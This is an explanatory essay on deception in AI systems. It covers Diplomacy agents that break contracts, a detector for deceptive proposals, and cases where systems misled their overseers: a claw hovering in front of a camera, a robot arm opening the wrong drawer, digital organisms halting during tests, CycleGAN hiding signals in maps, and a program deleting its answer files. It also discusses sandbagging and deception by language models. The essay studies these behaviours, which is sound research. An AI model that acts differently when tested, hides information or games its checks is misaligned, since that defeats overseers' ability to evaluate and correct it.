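In a DeepMind experiment, Diplomacy agents agree on formal contracts about their moves without using natural language, so anyone can check an agent's orders against what it agreed to. Cicero, by contrast, made its promises in English, and Diplodocus never made any, so it broke none when it attacked Zijlstra. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) describes the experiment, which the two and six colleagues published in Nature Communications.

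### How the agents negotiate

The team started with agents that played no-press Diplomacy and added a way to negotiate contracts, which restrict what two players may order. In one example, Red may not move its unit in Ruhr to Burgundy and must move its unit in Piedmont to Marseilles, and Green accepts a restriction in return. The agents negotiated under two sets of rules, the Mutual Proposal Protocol and the Propose-Choose Protocol.

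To find a good contract, an agent simulates many ways the next turn could go if both sides kept to it. It then looks for deals that benefit both players, using the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule from game theory. The rule picks the contract that maximizes

(A's value with the deal − A's value without it) × (B's value with the deal − B's value without it).

Suppose France and Germany each have a 10% chance of winning without a deal (the figures are invented):

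| Contract | France's chance | Germany's chance | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18% | 11% | 8 × 1 = 8 |
| Second | 14% | 13% | 4 × 3 = 12 |

The rule selects the second contract, even though the first raises the sum of the two chances by more. A very lopsided deal scores badly because one of the gains is close to zero, and a deal that leaves either side worse off is not mutually beneficial.

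The first agents, called Baseline Negotiators, always kept their contracts. They did significantly better under both protocols than agents that could not communicate. This is to be expected given DORA's trouble with unfamiliar partners, since agents with a contract agree in advance who attacks and who supports.

### Why agreements need to bind

Agents that learn only from their own rewards can fail to form an alliance even when it would obviously help them. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) show this in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* with a three-player game called Matching. Each player chooses one of two actions. If all three choose the same action, each gets 1/3. Otherwise the odd one out gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each.

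Suppose one player stubbornly chooses the first action every time. The other two could both choose the second and get 1/2 each, but either of them gets nothing by trying it alone. If a player's partner chooses the second action with probability x, the player can expect:

- x/2 from choosing the second action
- x/2 + (1 − x)/3 from choosing the first.

The first action is better unless x is exactly 1, so any doubt about the partner pushes a learner towards it. In the experiments, both learners ended up copying the stubborn player and got 1/3 each. Hughes and colleagues randomly generated 1,000 three-player games, and in 54% of them a player with a fixed policy could put the other two in this general kind of dilemma.

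Their remedy was to let agents sign contracts. In a simple model of economic competition, agents with contracts did better than those without. Similarly, *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018) found that self-interested agents learned to negotiate fairly when their messages were verifiable and binding. Non-binding messages, which economists call cheap talk, helped agents that cared about one another's rewards but did not help selfish ones.

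Diplomacy's own rules don't bind players to their agreements, so the DeepMind team went on to test what happens when some agents can break their contracts.

### Two agents that break their word

The Simple Deviator agrees to a contract and then moves as if it had not, though some of its orders may comply by chance. The Conditional Deviator assumes its partner will keep the contract and accordingly chooses the orders that look best for itself. For example, if Germany has agreed to stay out of Burgundy, a French Conditional Deviator can leave Burgundy empty and use the spare unit against Germany.

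Both the Simple Deviator and the Conditional Deviator did significantly better than the Baseline Negotiators, and Bachrach and Kramár describe the Conditional Deviator's advantage as overwhelming. The difference makes sense because the Simple Deviator gains only the freedom to choose its own moves, while the Conditional Deviator also uses what the contract reveals about its partner's next orders.

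A Baseline Negotiator values a contract by simulating turns in which both sides keep it. When the partner is a deviator, those simulations are wrong, and the negotiator may accept a contract that leaves it worse off. The victim's mistaken belief is easy to identify in this experiment, whereas with Loeliger's fold or Zijlstra's lowered guard we had to infer it from the action or rely on the player's own account.

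The deceiver's purpose is harder to establish. The Simple Deviator ignores its contracts when it chooses moves, so it does not choose them to affect anyone's beliefs. The Conditional Deviator relies on its partner's trust when it picks an attack. But this would be intentional deception only if it also made the promise to win that trust, and nothing in Bachrach and Kramár's description suggests that it did. It resembles someone who signs a contract in the ordinary way and later notices that they would gain by breaking it.

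### Shunning and punishing violators

The team then built two kinds of agent that respond to broken contracts. Binary Negotiators stop communicating with any agent that has broken an agreement with them. Sanctioning Agents change their goal so that they try to reduce the violator's prospects as well as improve their own.

Shunning and sanctions both reduced the advantage of breaking contracts, but sanctions reduced it more. Shunning only deprives the violator of future deals with that victim, which may matter little if it has just captured the victim's centres. A Sanctioning Agent will also use its own units to try to make the violator lose.

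The deviators described so far did not account for any of this, so the team added a Learned Deviator, which adjusted its behaviour over many games against Sanctioning Agents. It breaks a contract only when the immediate gain is large enough and the other player's ability to retaliate is small enough.

An invented example shows why this leads to late betrayals. Suppose breaking a contract adds 5 percentage points to an agent's chance of winning, and punishment then takes away half a point per turn until the game ends. An agent that betrays with 40 turns left gains 5 points and loses 20, but with six turns left it loses only 3. Betrayal therefore raises the agent's chance of winning only in the last nine turns, or earlier if the victim is too weak to do much damage.

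The Learned Deviator kept more than 99.7% of its contracts and broke the few others late in the game. It still did slightly better than the Sanctioning Agents, so sanctions made betrayal rare but did not make it unprofitable.

Keeping 99.7% of contracts is also weak evidence about an agent's policy. An agent that breaks three contracts in a thousand, each when breaking it helps most, could have almost the same record as one that breaks three by accident. Only the timing of the violations would distinguish them. We would also expect the Learned Deviator to break many more contracts among agents that never retaliate, because it learned restraint to avoid punishment.

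Punishing a violator can also set the punisher back, because a unit sent to do it is not capturing centres elsewhere. The other players benefit from the violator's decline without using their own units. Bachrach and Kramár report that the team also studied Sanctioning Agents that might break contracts themselves, or give up sanctions when these set them back too much. They conclude that such pressures could gradually erode cooperation. They suggest having the same agents meet over several games or giving them reputations, neither of which Diplodocus's anonymous tournament did.

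### What the researchers built in

The researchers wrote the negotiation rules, decided that some agents would ignore their contracts, and designed the Sanctioning Agents to retaliate against agents that broke theirs. Optimization only determined when the Learned Deviator should break a contract, so the experiment is not a case of AI agents discovering betrayal.

Under Park and colleagues' definition of deception, training has to explain the false beliefs. The Simple Deviator disregards contracts because somebody programmed it to. The Learned Deviator fits the definition better, because its late betrayals result from adjusting its behaviour to win more games, but its designers still gave it the option of betrayal.

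The experiment shows that betrayal greatly benefits an agent when the others always keep their word and never retaliate, but benefits it only slightly, and only with good timing, when they punish betrayal. A learning agent free to keep or break contracts would therefore have a reason to break them in the first group. Because the deviators were designed to break agreements, the experiment doesn't show whether a learning agent would discover this by itself, or how quickly.

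Language models provide some evidence that promise-breaking can appear without anyone designing it. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) reports promises and betrayals by general-purpose models with no special training for the game. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that such models departed from publicly announced actions in about 56.6% of scenarios. But these models learned from human writing, which is full of broken promises, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what an agent that learned only from rewards would do.

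### Detecting offers that are too good to be true

The quantities an agent uses to decide when to break a promise can also help its victim. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a detector for deceptive proposals in ordinary Diplomacy, where players write to each other in English. The detector uses Cicero's value function, which estimates how well each player will do after a given set of orders.

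The detector first translates a message into proposed orders for the sender and the recipient. It then calculates three differences:

- **Bait** is what the recipient would gain by accepting the proposal instead of following their own plan, if the sender kept their word.
- **Switch** is what the recipient would lose if they accepted and the sender did something else.
- **Edge** is what a treacherous sender would gain from the recipient accepting.

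For example, suppose Italy makes France an offer, with invented values for each outcome. France's prospects are worth 0.16 if it follows its own plan and Italy does as it promised, 0.20 if both carry out the deal, and 0.08 if France complies and Italy attacks. The bait is 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04, and the switch is 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12. If attacking is worth 0.25 to Italy when France complies and 0.17 when it does not, the edge is 0.25 − 0.17 = 0.08. All three are positive, so France has reason to be suspicious. A small neural network uses these three numbers and a numerical summary of the message's wording to determine whether to flag the message.

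Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the detector on messages from 12 games in which the human players had marked their own lies. These labels are unusually good evidence because the senders knew whether they were lying. The test set had 1,000 messages, 80 of which were lies.

| Detector | Share of flagged messages that were lies | Share of lies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Value-based detector | 95% | 24% |
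| Language model judging each message directly | 9.5% | 55% |

The value-based detector flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies. The language model, a small version of Llama 3.1, flagged almost half of all messages. Since only 8% of the messages were lies, its flags were barely more accurate than picking messages at random.

The 95% figure comes from only 20 flagged messages, so the true value could plausibly be as low as 75%. In a second test, which used games between people and Cicero that Meta had collected, the detector flagged 1.4% of messages, and human reviewers judged 73% of those to be deceptive. The reviewers compared each sender's promise with the sender's final orders, so they could have mistaken a change of mind for a lie.

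The detector missed 61 of the 80 lies in the first test. In 41 of the missed cases, it had no explicit proposal to evaluate. Wongkamjan and colleagues corrected the translations of the other 20 by hand, but this raised the share of lies caught to only 30%. The result is disappointing because the tool was explicitly meant to catch as many lies as possible, though players could take its rare warnings seriously.

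The detector's single false alarm came when Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian manoeuvre and kept its word, although it could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia. The three values measure whether a lie would benefit the player, and an honest player often has the same opportunity as a dishonest one. The Learned Deviator would be difficult for such a detector to judge because it passes up most of its chances to gain from a betrayal.

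Formal contracts would remove the translation problem, since they already specify the moves. The detector would still need a value function to compare the outcomes of keeping and breaking a promise. Cicero has one because Diplomacy has fixed rules, a known list of legal orders and a clear way to win. Wongkamjan and colleagues mention trade negotiations as a possible extension, but someone would first have to work out what the parties could do and how much they valued each outcome.

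<!-- Note for the editor, not part of the section: I did not use S5. The researcher reports that the journal's copy of that article was refused as "not to be used", with an instruction not to look for it elsewhere, and asks for confirmation that this copy may be used; I found no such confirmation. The experiment is told from S7 instead, so the exact win ratios and the step-by-step workings of the two protocols are missing. They can be added if S5 is cleared. -->

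## Systems without language that misled their evaluators

The detector for deceptive Diplomacy proposals judged messages that players had already sent, and its verdicts did not change how anyone played. But the verdicts of an overseer (a person or test that trains, judges or supervises a system) often change the system. When those verdicts decide which behaviour training keeps, training can keep behaviour that only looks good to the overseer. Researchers have reported this in a simulated robot hand, a robot arm, self-copying computer programs and a pair of image translators, none of which produced language.

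### The claw in front of the camera

Nobody can easily write down a reward for a good backflip, but most people know one when they see it. Christiano and his co-authors at OpenAI and DeepMind used this to train simulated robots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe three processes that run at the same time:

1. A policy controls the robot, and the training algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
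2. A person watches pairs of video clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns to assign rewards that explain the person's choices.

The predictor turns choices into rewards with this formula, where a clip's reward is the total over its length:

chance of preferring clip A = exp(reward of A) / (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B))

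If people prefer A nine times out of ten, A's reward has to be about 2.2 higher than B's. If they pick each clip half the time, the rewards have to be equal. (Christiano and colleagues also allow for some careless answers.)

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same project, reports that a robot whose task was to grasp an object instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

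This worked because one camera gives little information about depth. A hand hovering in front of a ball can cover the same part of the picture as a hand closed around it. If people can't tell the two apart, they will choose each about half the time, and the predictor will give both the same reward. Hovering is also much easier, because the hand only has to be somewhere on the line between the camera and the ball. To grasp the ball, it has to reach the right depth and close its fingers at the right moment. A policy that learns by trial and error will probably find hovering first, and it then has nothing to gain from learning to grasp.

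OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. Hovering should have lost its advantage once people could see that the hand was too close to the camera. Christiano and colleagues had already allowed for a milder version of this problem in their other robot tasks. The standard rewards for those tasks penalised large torques (turning forces), but a person watching a video can't see torque, so the researchers removed the penalties.

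Park and colleagues count the claw as a case of deception. It meets their behavioural standard if the raters believed that the claw had grasped the object, but there is little evidence that they did. OpenAI describes the case in a few sentences and an animation. It writes that such policies "trick the evaluators", but does not report what any rater believed. The raters only had to pick the better of two clips, so some may have chosen the hovering claw because it seemed closer to the object. Park and colleagues cite a paper by Christiano and colleagues for the case, but that paper does not mention it.

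Park and colleagues also point out that the system had no explicit awareness of the human evaluator, and that the deception came from the structure of its training. The raters never appeared in the robot's world, and their choices affected the policy only through the predictor's scores, so the policy could learn which hand positions scored well without representing a person, a camera or a belief.

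*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) mathematically analyzes the general problem of how systems can mislead people who give feedback after seeing only part of what happened. One possible result, which it calls "deceptive inflation", is that a system makes its performance look better than it is.

### The robot arm that opened the wrong drawer

OpenAI did not report a comparison with a robot trained on a more accurate reward. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison, using a robot arm and a neural network as the judge. The judge, Robometer, receives eight frames of an attempt and a written instruction, and estimates the probability that the robot succeeded. The robot's policy uses no language and chooses movements from its current observations.

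The task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Luo and colleagues trained a policy further in simulation ten times, starting from the same version each time. Five runs used Robometer's scores as the reward, and the other five used the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened.

| Policy | Opened the middle drawer | Failed, but opened the upper drawer further |
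|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Trained on Robometer's scores | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% |

Since only the reward differed, Robometer's scores must have caused the extra mistakes. The same thing happened on a real robot in 120 trials of each kind of policy. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. This rose to 24.2% after training on Robometer's scores, but only to 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

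Luo and colleagues explain this with a rule much like the one Diplodocus used, in which training multiplies the frequency of each outcome by an amount that grows with its score. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, so it scores higher than most failed attempts, which achieve very little. Suppose training doubles (an invented figure) the weight of both successes and wrong-drawer failures and leaves other failures unchanged. From the starting rates in the table, successes would rise to 26% and wrong-drawer failures to 21%. Wrong-drawer failures can become more common even if they score no higher than successes, as long as they score higher than the failures they replace.

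A developer could easily miss the problem, because the robot's success rate does improve and Robometer looks accurate overall. Given one success and one failure by the original policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer.

Luo and colleagues' remedy, like OpenAI's white lines, changes what the judge sees. Before scoring an attempt, they redrew the frames to show every object not named in the instruction in its starting position, so opening the upper drawer no longer looked like progress. Policies trained on these scores succeeded about as often as those trained on the simulator's record, and opened the wrong drawer about as rarely.

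I hesitate to call the robot's behaviour deception. The claw benefited from information missing from the picture, but the arm opened the wrong drawer in full view and the judge still scored it incorrectly. This counts as behavioural deception only if a mistaken score counts as a false belief, or if the one deceived is the developer, who may wrongly believe that the robot is learning only to open the right drawer.

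### Digital organisms that stopped replicating when tested

A system can also mislead a simple automatic test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by Charles Ofria of Michigan State University on digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) describes a system called Avida, in which such organisms compete for the resources they need to reproduce, and copying errors produce mutants. The organisms can also read binary numbers from their environment, do logical calculations with them and output the results.

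In Ofria's experiment, organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster, and so replicate faster. He was studying how organisms cope with a high mutation rate, and wanted to keep improvements in replication speed from confusing the results. He had the system pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's replication speed in a separate test environment. The system eliminated any mutant that replicated faster than its parent.

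Replication rates stayed constant at first, then unexpectedly began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. The test removed only mutants that replicated faster than their parents, so a mutant that was fast outside the test survived because it did not replicate during it.

Evolution would favour this response if the test inputs seldom occur in normal life. An organism then loses little by halting when it receives them, and its descendants can become faster without the test detecting the change.

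Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs, drawn from the same distribution as in normal life. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an organism that performs a task half the time, and so has a 50% chance of not performing it during the test and passing as slow. If it passes, it can still perform the task afterwards and replicate faster. This gives it an advantage over organisms that always perform the task, which fail the test, and over those that never do, which gain no speed from it. The system tested organisms only when they mutated, so one lucky pass could also protect all of an organism's exact copies.

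Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. Organisms no longer faced a separate test that they could recognise or pass by luck.

Halting on the fixed inputs fits the behavioural standard well. The organisms regularly behaved differently when tested, and they survived because the result was wrong. Ofria was misled for a while, since he expected the test to keep replication rates from improving. Performing a task at random is a weaker case, because the organism behaves the same way in the test as elsewhere, and the error comes from too small a sample. Testing each mutant many times would expose this trick, whereas repeated tests with the fixed inputs would have given the same wrong answer every time.

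Park and colleagues call this "cheating the safety test" and compare it to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which limited their emissions only under test conditions. The comparison fits the behaviour, but Volkswagen programmed its cars to do this, while nobody programmed the organisms to halt. Ofria was also only trying to hold one variable constant, not testing for safety.

Lehman and colleagues give no data for this story, so we don't know how common the halting organisms became or how many times Ofria ran the experiment. But Ofria is a co-author, and his successive fixes support his explanation, because changing the fixed inputs should not have helped unless the organisms were responding to them.

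### CycleGAN's hidden signal

CycleGAN is a method for training two neural networks to translate between two kinds of image. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, used it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned photographs into maps, and the other turned maps into photographs. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

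Training judged the results in two ways. Networks called discriminators tried to tell the generated images from real ones, which pushed the translators to make realistic maps and photographs. There was also a penalty for losing information in a round trip:

penalty = difference between a photograph and the one rebuilt from its map + difference between a map and the one rebuilt from its photograph

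The penalty was meant to make each map represent the content of its photograph, for example by showing a building where the photograph had one. Maps leave out roof colours and the positions of trees, so an ordinary map doesn't contain enough information to rebuild its photograph exactly. Yet the rebuilt photographs were almost identical to the originals. One perfectly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed that area as solid grey.

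Chu and colleagues found the missing detail in a faint, fine-grained pattern spread over the map. Boosting the contrast revealed variation throughout areas that had looked blank. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as stronger noise did, and saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied gradually across the map had much less effect. The second network was therefore relying mostly on the faint pattern rather than on the roads and buildings that people could see.

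Chu and colleagues also made two edited copies of a photograph of a grass field, each with a tree added in a different place, and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, the rebuilt photograph contained both trees. These experiments are much stronger evidence than the anecdotes about the claw and the organisms, because the researchers altered the hidden signal and observed the effect.

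The signal was faint because the discriminator could have recognised the map as a fake if it had shown the dots clearly, but leaving them out would have incurred a penalty on the round trip. The two networks also adapted to each other during training, and smaller and smaller changes to a map became enough to make the second network produce a chosen photograph.

CycleGAN is a borderline case because it is not an agent. It turns one image into another and does not act in a world or pursue goals over time. No person judged the maps during training, so hiding the signal from people was a side effect, like the destruction of Alice's car in the earlier example. The designers did want the translators to fool the discriminators, since that is how the translators learn to make realistic images.

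The low round-trip penalty was misleading because a researcher could take it as evidence that the visible map had captured the photograph's content, when most of the detail came from the hidden signal. This fits the behavioural standard only loosely, because the researcher's false belief did not help CycleGAN meet its training objective. Chu and colleagues themselves put "cheat" in quotation marks. They suggest giving the map an extra channel to carry the missing information, so that training would not favour hiding it in the picture.

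Dharna and colleagues describe CycleGAN as a case of collusion between networks, and report a less well-understood example from PAIRED, a method for generating training tasks. In PAIRED, one network sets tasks for two learners and is rewarded for the gap between their scores. The developers used this gap to estimate how much the weaker learner could still improve. In a robotics experiment, the task-setter seemed to apply stronger forces to one learner than to the other, so the gap reflected unequal treatment rather than the weaker learner's room for improvement. The researchers did not establish how the task-setter told the learners apart.

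### Selection without a plan

These systems could mislead their overseers because an overseer's judgement or test decided which behaviour training or evolution kept. When a rater's choices set the reward, a rater who mistakes hovering for grasping in a video teaches the robot to hover. The systems didn't need language, because the overseers were judging video clips, replication rates and images. Repeated selection found the misleading behaviour, so no system had to strategise or work out what its overseer believed.

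None of the reports contains evidence of strategic deception, and the case for intentional deception is weak. Ward and his co-authors test for intention by asking whether a system would behave differently if the outcome were already guaranteed. If Ofria had switched off his test and guaranteed every mutant's survival, an organism with the halting code would still have halted on the fixed inputs. Its descendants could have stopped doing so only through further mutations. The trained claw would presumably have kept hovering even if the raters had approved of everything, and the CycleGAN network would have kept adding its signal even if nobody rebuilt the photographs. Like a finished poker policy, these systems could adapt, if at all, only through further training or evolution.

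A system can also exploit its reward without misleading anyone. Dharna and colleagues retell the case of an agent trained on the score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. The score was a bad measure of racing, but it was an accurate count of points, and anyone watching could see what the boat was doing. By contrast, Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment with GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. The test compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the test then gave perfect scores to that program and to others that were still broken.

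Researchers usually discovered the problem through evidence that they had not used for selection. They found the broken GenProg programs by inspecting them by hand. Ofria noticed replication rates rising in the main population, and Luo and colleagues could check the simulator to see which drawer had opened. Such evidence may become less reliable once researchers also use it for selection, as Ofria found when organisms began to pass even his randomised test. His last fix worked better because it measured how fast the organisms replicated in their normal environment, which was what he wanted to control.

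## Whether deception learned in a game can reach human overseers

Pluribus bluffed professionals out of pots, but nobody has reported it misleading the researchers who built it. A simple argument implies that it never could, however well it learned to bluff:

1. The program's inputs and actions all belong to the game. Pluribus receives cards and bets, and can only fold, call or raise.
2. Its reward depends only on the game. Pluribus trained to win chips, and the rules settle who wins them.
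3. It has no representation of an overseer. Nothing in its calculations stands for a developer, a test or a decision about its future.
4. Any deception it has learned can therefore be aimed only at other players, through the moves of the game.

Deception learned in a game is confined to that game. The argument for this works well for a finished poker program, but mostly because of its premise about reward. Its premises about inputs and overseers give developers less assurance than they seem to.

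### How much each premise protects

Ofria's digital organisms evolved to halt in his test, though the only sign of a test was its repeated inputs. Game inputs, such as the bets in poker, can contain a similar clue. In self-play, a poker program plays only copies of itself, while in an evaluation it usually plays people or other programs, which bet differently. An unfamiliar betting style is therefore a fairly good sign of a test.

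A program's actions also affect what happens outside the game, because developers read its match records to judge how strong it is and what to change. If a program played worse than it could in evaluations, they would underestimate it. Pluribus could make the bad bets this would require, but its training did not reward doing so.

The claw had no representation of the raters, but it still looked to them as if it were grasping the ball. A system's lack of any representation of its overseers therefore gives them little protection. It rules out strategic deception, but the system can still meet the behavioural standard for deception.

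Misleading a developer cannot increase a poker program's reward, because the rules of the game determine how many chips it wins. Developers do affect the final program by choosing which version to keep, but picking one version out of 16 supplies at most four bits of information, the equivalent of four yes-or-no answers. That might favour a version whose test results happened to make it look better than it was, but it is far too little to build an elaborate trick that none of the versions already had. DeepNash, by comparison, learned from the results of 5.5 billion games.

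### Adding human scores or wider inputs

Suppose developers think their poker program bluffs too much, and hire raters to mark it down for every bluff they see. The raters see the program's cards only when an opponent calls. In the small poker game described earlier, an opponent at equilibrium calls half of all pot-sized bets, so the raters would see about 50 of every 100 bluffs. If the program bet 10,000 chips into a pot of 100, the opponent would call only 1% of the time, and the raters would see about one bluff in 100.

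Training would then favour enormous bluffs. The raters would conclude that the program had almost stopped bluffing, though it might be bluffing more than before. This could happen without the program having language, new inputs or any idea that raters exist. Only the premise about reward would have failed. The developers could fix this by showing the raters every hand, much as OpenAI added white lines to help people judge the claw's distance from the ball.

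If developers gave a game-playing program their schedule of tests, its inputs would no longer come only from the game, and it could learn to represent when it was being evaluated. This information would be of little use as long as its reward was chips. If raters also influenced the reward, the program would have information about its overseers and something to gain by misleading them.

Many language models are closer to that position. Park and colleagues noted in 2023 that these models could already answer questions about their own capabilities, their training and who had trained them. The researchers suggest that future models may be able to tell whether they are in training, being evaluated or operating without direct oversight.

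In the example with the raters, however, the program learns a new kind of deception from the new reward, rather than using on people a skill it learned against opponents. Whether deception can carry over without such a reward depends on what game-playing systems learn and how far that learning generalizes.

### Planning inside game networks

Some game networks look ahead even when nobody has programmed them to. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network that suggests moves for the chess program Leela Chess Zero. They ran it without the program's usual search, on puzzles that seemed to require thinking ahead. Altering the network's activity on the squares involved in later moves had unusually large effects on its choice of current move. In positions with a single best line of play, a probe (a small model trained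 to read information from a network's activity) identified the best move two turns ahead 92% of the time.

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues examined an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, with no planning procedure built in. Using probes, they could read from its network's activity where it would later walk and push the boxes. They could also make the agent follow a different plan by editing that activity. This is stronger evidence of planning than the probes alone, because a network can contain information that it never uses.

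Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that an agent of the same type sometimes walks in circles on difficult levels, which gives its network extra steps of computation before it has to commit to a push. A person watching might wrongly think it was lost, but this would not be deception by the agent, since it gains nothing from being underestimated.

These results weaken the view that game networks only react to the current position. A network that plans could in principle plan a feint or a betrayal. But the plans researchers found concern pieces on a board and boxes in a maze, and planning inside a game is different from being aware of being trained or tested. The network in the Generals.io agent tracked the enemy general's likely location, which is also part of the game.

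A network would normally learn to represent its overseer only if its inputs contained some sign of the overseer and using that sign increased its reward. In self-play for chips or wins, the inputs may contain a slight sign, because opponents in evaluations play differently from those in training, but using it generally doesn't increase the reward.

Researchers could test this argument, which rests on how training works. They could train a probe to tell from a poker or Stratego network's activity whether a game was self-play or a match against a person. The probe might well succeed, since people have recognisable habits. The researchers would then need to edit that activity and see whether the network's play changed. If it did, the network might still only be adapting to a weaker or more unusual opponent, so they should repeat the experiment with unfamiliar programs, in games that nobody uses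 to evaluate the network.

### General methods, separate networks

Programs for different games often share a method. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) describes ReBeL, which learned two-player poker and Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice. Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues introduced Student of Games, which learned chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a fugitive whose position they rarely see.

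The researchers trained a separate network for each game, so these results don't show that one program has learned to bluff in general. A network for poker has inputs for cards and bets, and outputs for folding, calling and raising. It has no input for a map of London and no output for moving a detective. If programs trained by the same method bluff in two games, each network learned to do so separately.

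Deception may not even carry over to new players of the same game. DORA's habits in Diplomacy worked among copies of itself but failed among people, whose orders meant something different. Whether a signal misleads depends on how the target interprets it, so a program that has learned to fool its copies may not fool anyone else.

### Language models trained on games

Language models are a better place to look for deception that spreads beyond a game, because they use the same network and the same medium, text, to play a game and to answer a user. They are outside the class of systems discussed in the earlier cases, but if deception learned in games does not spread in language models, it is unlikely to spread in a poker network.

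Some benefits of game training carry over to other tasks. The SPIRAL project (2025) trained language models by self-play on text versions of two-player games such as Kuhn poker. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this improved their general reasoning. These gains are not evidence about honesty, because poker rewards calculating odds as well as concealing cards, and calculating odds is useful in many other tasks.

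In a more direct test, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on Werewolves, Undercover and Insider, three hidden-role games. In each game, a majority tries to find a hidden side, which tries to avoid detection. The model first imitated turns from games that stronger models had won. It then practised against another model, Gemma-3-27B, with a reward based on whether its side won and a penalty for moves the game software could not parse.

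They tested the model on these three games and three new ones, both against Gemma and against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never met in training. The win rates, with all six games combined, were:

| Role and opponent | After imitation only | After training on wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority side, against Gemma | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority side, against the unfamiliar model | 40.8% | 57.2% |
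| Hidden side, against Gemma | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden side, against the unfamiliar model | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Against the unfamiliar opponent, the model kept almost all of its gains in finding hidden players but lost its gains in staying hidden. Each figure comes from 360 games, so the test could have missed a real gain of a few percentage points, but almost certainly not one of 22. The model seems to have learned what Gemma in particular would fail to notice. When He and colleagues also rated the model on 17 varied competitive games, they found no significant improvement in the bluffing category.

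The model was then tested outside games on AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has an incentive to conceal negative information. After the game training, outright lies became less common, partial lies more common, and truthful answers stayed about as frequent. This comes closest to testing whether deception itself transfers, and the result is mixed. Game training seems to have changed how the model deceived people more than how often it did.

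However, the model also practised on the majority side, where it learned to share private information more openly and to check other players' claims. This may have offset any effect of practising concealment. An experiment could separate these effects by training one copy of the model only in hidden roles and another only in majority roles, then comparing them on the same conversations.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports another null result. Rewarding language models only for winning hidden-role games did not reliably teach them to play well, apparently because the result of a long conversation gives little indication of which remarks helped. Training was better at teaching the models to read other players, for example to infer their roles and predict their decisions. Rewarding both reading and influencing others improved play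 further. Rewarding only the final result, which was enough for DeepNash over billions of games, may therefore be a poor way to teach deception through conversation.

Language models can also deceive in games they weren't specially trained to play. *Four Bridges* (2026) introduced a new game and found that every frontier model tested deceived others in it without being told to. Deception rates averaged 73% and ranged from 6% to 100% across models. The paper suggests that the models learned the structure of deception from human text, and that later training may have encouraged deception where it raised their reward. Because the game was new, the models must have acquired the tendency elsewhere, but the experiment can't show that it came from other games.

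Two methods for making models more honest also worked in the game. Researchers had developed both on situations where a model reports on itself, and in *Four Bridges* they reduced deception by similar amounts. One method steered the model towards honesty, and the other trained it to be honest. Other players believed the steered model's longer warnings more often than the trained model's shorter ones, which they sometimes doubted.

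The effects of harmful training can apparently spread to other tasks as well. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) fine-tuned language models on examples of misaligned behaviour, none of them games, and reports dishonesty on separate tests, such as a model saying that a product is safe despite indicating elsewhere that the product is unsafe. These experiments make it plausible that a language model's deception could spread beyond games, but none shows it happening. They give even less reason to expect it from a network that can only place bets.

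### The case for regulating game programs

Park and colleagues nevertheless argue that any AI system capable of deception should by default count as high-risk or unacceptable-risk under the European Union's AI Act, including "special-use" systems built for one purpose, such as the game program AlphaStar. The Act, whose lower levels are minimal and limited risk, bans unacceptable-risk systems. Developers of high-risk systems would have to test regularly for deception, keep logs, report incidents to regulators and allow effective human oversight. Park and colleagues would also make developers delay releasing any AI system until reliable safety tests had shown it to be trustworthy.

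Some of these duties make little sense for a poker program. Park and colleagues want developers to flag potentially deceptive outputs to the user. If the user is the opponent, Pluribus would have to announce its bluffs, which would make them useless.

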